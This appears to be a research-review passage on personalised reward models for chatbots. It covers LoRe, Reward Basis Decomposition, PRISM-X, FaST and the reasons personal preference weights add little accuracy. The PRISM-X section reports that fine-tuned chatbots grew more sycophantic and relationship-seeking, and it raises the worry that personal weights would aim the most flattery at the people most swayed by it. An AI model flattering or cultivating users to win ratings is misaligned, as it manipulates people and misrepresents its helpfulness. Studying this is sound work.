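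Barreto and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic raters, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices, more than a pooled model did. The researchers also tried taking the features from a pooled reward model and learning only the personal weights. That worked no better than pooling, perhaps because pooled training discards features that raters disagree about.

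These raters were easy to learn from because they never contradicted themselves. In a second test, eight or ten existing reward models served as the raters, and the researchers kept only pairs on which more than two models disagreed with the majority. The personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. Barreto and colleagues expect larger gains with real people, but neither test used human raters.

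### LoRe and weights that can't be negative

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same design. The name is short for low-rank reward modelling, which represents everyone's preferences as different mixtures of a few basic scores. Each rater's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

This misrepresents raters with opposite tastes. If the only basic score is for polish, every rater has a weight of 1 on it, and the model predicts that even people who dislike polish will choose the polished answer. LoRe can avoid this by learning a second basic score that rewards plainness. Someone who likes polish might then have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and someone who dislikes it 0.1 and 0.9. But this uses two basic scores to describe one feature, when one would be enough if weights could be negative.

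In published results, LoRe predicted raters' choices more accurately than a pooled model did. On PRISM, with only about four training examples per person, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly and the pooled model 62.5%. On a set of Reddit summaries judged by 40 workers, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%.

The PRISM result doesn't hold up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the data preparation code released by Bose and colleagues. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list, which added stray brackets and quotation marks that a model could use to tell them apart. Accuracy on test data was about 98% with the error and about 59% without it, no better than the ready-made reward model that LoRe builds on. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private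 correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error affected the published figures. They didn't rerun the test on summaries, so that smaller gain may still stand.

### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits the weights of each rater u into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is how far rater u's weights differ from it. Weights can be negative, so one basic score can serve people with opposite tastes. In a test with simulated raters and a single basic score, this method correctly predicted 89.0% of choices, while LoRe predicted 50.9%, about the same as guessing. With two basic scores, LoRe reached 88.8%.

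The split also makes it easy to measure what the personal weights contribute, by setting every δ_u to zero so that everybody shares one model and checking how much accuracy changes. The test on Community Alignment used 200 raters with a median of 225 pairs each. The full method was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the ready-made reward model, but the personal weights contributed nothing to this gain. Including them changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. On PRISM, a rater's own weights predicted their choices no better than another rater's weights did.

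The result barely changed when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps personal weights small, or when they looked only at the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs. They also fitted personal weights for 60 raters whose data had not been used in training. Predictions were 1.2 points worse than with the shared weights alone when the personal weights were fitted on five comparisons per person, and 0.5 points worse when they were fitted on 50.

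Such a null result might only mean that the method can't detect personal taste. To check, the researchers created 60 simulated raters with known and often conflicting preferences. A rater's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM's real responses, with one group of raters favouring a feature and the other disliking it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person.

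These controls rule out a broken method, but they give less assurance that it can detect weak preferences. The simulated raters were always consistent, while real people often contradict themselves. The researchers also dropped pairs about which a rater was nearly indifferent. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

I think the choice of features is a second gap. Both this method and LoRe take their features from a frozen reward model that scores a response the same way for everyone. If pooled training discards contested features, as Barreto and colleagues' test suggests, personal weights can't recover them. The planted preferences don't test this, because they used features the frozen model already represented.

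### PRISM-X: asking the same people again

Predicting old labels is also an indirect test of personalisation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that the user should ideally judge a personalised response. The reward models trained for that paper correlated only weakly with human ratings of such responses, at about 0.3.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did ask the users. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred each chatbot's first response, and how its rating on a 100-point scale after the whole conversation compared with the base model's.

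| Chatbot | What it learned about preferences | First choice | Rating against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Everyone's PRISM preferences, plus a learned code for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | Everyone's PRISM preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | Nothing from PRISM | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | A written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The researchers trained the first two chatbots directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The personal code works much like a reward-feature model because it is a weighted mixture of components that all participants share.

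Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM, with or without personalisation. When people's first choice was one of the two fine-tuned chatbots, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time. That lead was borderline statistically significant, and after a full conversation neither chatbot was clearly ranked first more often. The personalised chatbot's ratings were higher by 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant lead. But the two chatbots' training objectives also differed, and there was no comparison with a chatbot using another participant's code, so this lead may not come from personal information.

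Outdated preferences are unlikely to explain the small margin. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

Length explains part of the fine-tuned chatbots' advantage over the base model. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The extra 49 characters would therefore raise the odds by about 25%. The pooled chatbot's odds were 31% higher than the base model's, and the personalised chatbot's were 46% higher. After an adjustment for length, the personalised chatbot still had a clear advantage over the base model, while the pooled one lost more of its advantage.

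The fine-tuned chatbots also flattered people more and behaved more like friends. A language model scored every conversation on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences, by 0.63. With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy and 1.11 points higher for each additional point of relationship-seeking. The increase for specific, concrete answers was larger, at 4.88 points.

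Personal weights could make this problem worse. They reflect whatever influences a person's ratings, whether or not the person would approve of that influence on reflection. A chatbot trained on them might therefore use the most flattery with people whose ratings are most swayed by it.

### Gains from a few named features

Studies that personalise a few named features report better results. Movva and colleagues improved predictions on Community Alignment by personalising the weight on one formatting feature, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no improvement on the same dataset. Knowing in advance where people disagree may help, because it leaves only one number to estimate for each rater.

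*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose 20 features, such as how humorous a response is, from a questionnaire of prompts and possible responses. A smaller model scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5. The user then answers the questionnaire, and the method fits a personal weight for each feature.

With 50 answers per user, the twenty-weight model predicted 75.3% of choices among four explanations, while a full reward model fitted to the same answers predicted 72.0%. On a fantasy role-playing task with three options and 64 answers, the figures were 69.4% and 63.9%. The full reward model fitted its training answers almost perfectly, so it had memorised many of them, which a model with only twenty weights is less able to do.

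However, GPT-4o made all the choices, playing eight users and ten fantasy characters. The users covered every combination of three pairs of opposed preferences, such as child-friendly or expert-level answers, so they disagreed by design. *PRISM-X* gives some idea of how well GPT-4o can stand in for real people. When GPT-4o played each participant and read their actual conversations, it chose the same favourite chatbot as the participant in 40% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings matched on the favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o identified which chatbots were popular overall, but personalisation depends on individual choices.

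*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) studied real people's choices between actions in moral dilemmas and between films, rather than between chatbot responses. About 900 participants each made ten choices of each kind. A language model had found ten named dimensions for each domain, such as "privacy" for dilemmas and "emotional depth" for films. Among participants who only made choices, personal weights on these dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

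Some participants also checked what the model had inferred from each choice and removed anything wrong. This improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas and not at all for films, but people preferred the resulting description of their taste in both. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

These gains are compatible with the null results because the studies made different comparisons. Thonet and colleagues compared two ways of fitting one user, and Wojtowicz and colleagues compared good features with random ones. Neither group reports how well a pooled model would have done. Chatbot responses may also be harder to describe with a few dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method captured 6% of the variation between chatbot responses using 15 dimensions, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films using only ten.

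### Why lasting differences may add so little

Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between PRISM's participants, most of all in how much weight they gave to length. Yet learning each person's feature weights from that person's other conversations barely changed accuracy in ranking responses (−0.02 percentage points), though it slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves. There are at least four possible reasons why the personal weights helped so little.

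**A strong shared taste** limits what personal weights can add, even if a developer knows them exactly. If scores and ratings follow bell curves and have a correlation of R, the score puts this share of pairs in the right order:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(R) / π

The pooled model's accuracy on PRISM was 65.8%, which corresponds to explaining about 23% of the variation in ratings (R²). Raters' personal weights on length had a standard deviation of 0.17, so they account for about 3% of the variation (0.17²). Knowing every rater's length weight exactly would raise accuracy to only about 67%. Knowing their weights on all five features that showed clear lasting differences between raters would raise it to about 68%, if the features were unrelated.

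Other work also points to a large shared component. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Models given no information about the user still do better than chance, which the paper attributes to an overlap between personal and universal preferences. In Eldagla and colleagues' study, the shared weights worked as well for new raters as for the raters in the training data.

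**Too few judgements** would make personal weights unreliable. After n choices, the standard error of one weight on the Bradley–Terry scale is at least about

2 / (Δ × √n)

where Δ is the typical difference between two responses on that feature. On this scale, Chen and colleagues' estimate for length amounts to a standard deviation between people of about 0.2 for each standard deviation of length. If responses typically differ by one standard deviation, the error after 100 choices is also 0.2, as large as the differences that the developer wants to measure. Halving it would take 400 choices.

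PRISM's participants had a median of six conversations, far fewer than needed. Even Community Alignment may have too few comparisons per rater. A rater with 225 pairs had about 135 left for training after the researchers set some aside, which gives an error of 0.17. The planted preferences were easy to recover from 15 comparisons because they were far stronger.

Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's performance on new people can differ from its performance in training. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is tightest when each comes from a different rater. Learning good shared features therefore requires many raters, which conflicts with the need to collect many judgements from each person to learn their weights.

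**Responses that vary too little** have the same effect as too few judgements. By the formula above, halving the difference between responses quadruples the number of choices needed. PRISM told the chatbots to keep responses under 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the ratings, so people who like long answers rarely saw one. In Community Alignment, the longer response won only 50.8% of comparisons. The lengths may have been too similar to matter, or raters' opposite preferences may have cancelled out.

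**Weights that change with the request** are harder to summarise in one number per person. In PRISM, the weights on most features changed this way, not only the weight on length. A pooled model that reads the prompt can learn the changes that everyone shares, such as the extra weight on length for controversial topics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model may already be personalised if people with different tastes tend to ask different questions.

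A new dataset could separate these explanations. Each rater would judge several hundred pairs, many of which other raters would also judge. In some pairs, across several kinds of request, the two responses would have the same content but very different lengths or different formats.

| Explanation | What the new data would show |
|---|---|
| Strong shared taste | Personal weights are reliable but rarely change which response the model expects to win |
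| Too few judgements | A rater's own weights beat another rater's by a margin that grows with the number of judgements |
| Too little variation | Personal weights help on pairs with large differences, even after fairly few judgements |
| Weights that change with the request | A rater's weights are stable within one kind of request but not across kinds |

Raters should also judge some pairs twice, to show how much a model's predictions could still improve. In the small test described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices. If they were equally unsure about every pair, a perfect model of each person would predict 80% of their choices. If they were certain about some pairs and guessing on the rest, such a model would predict 68%, slightly more than the pooled model's 65.8% on PRISM.
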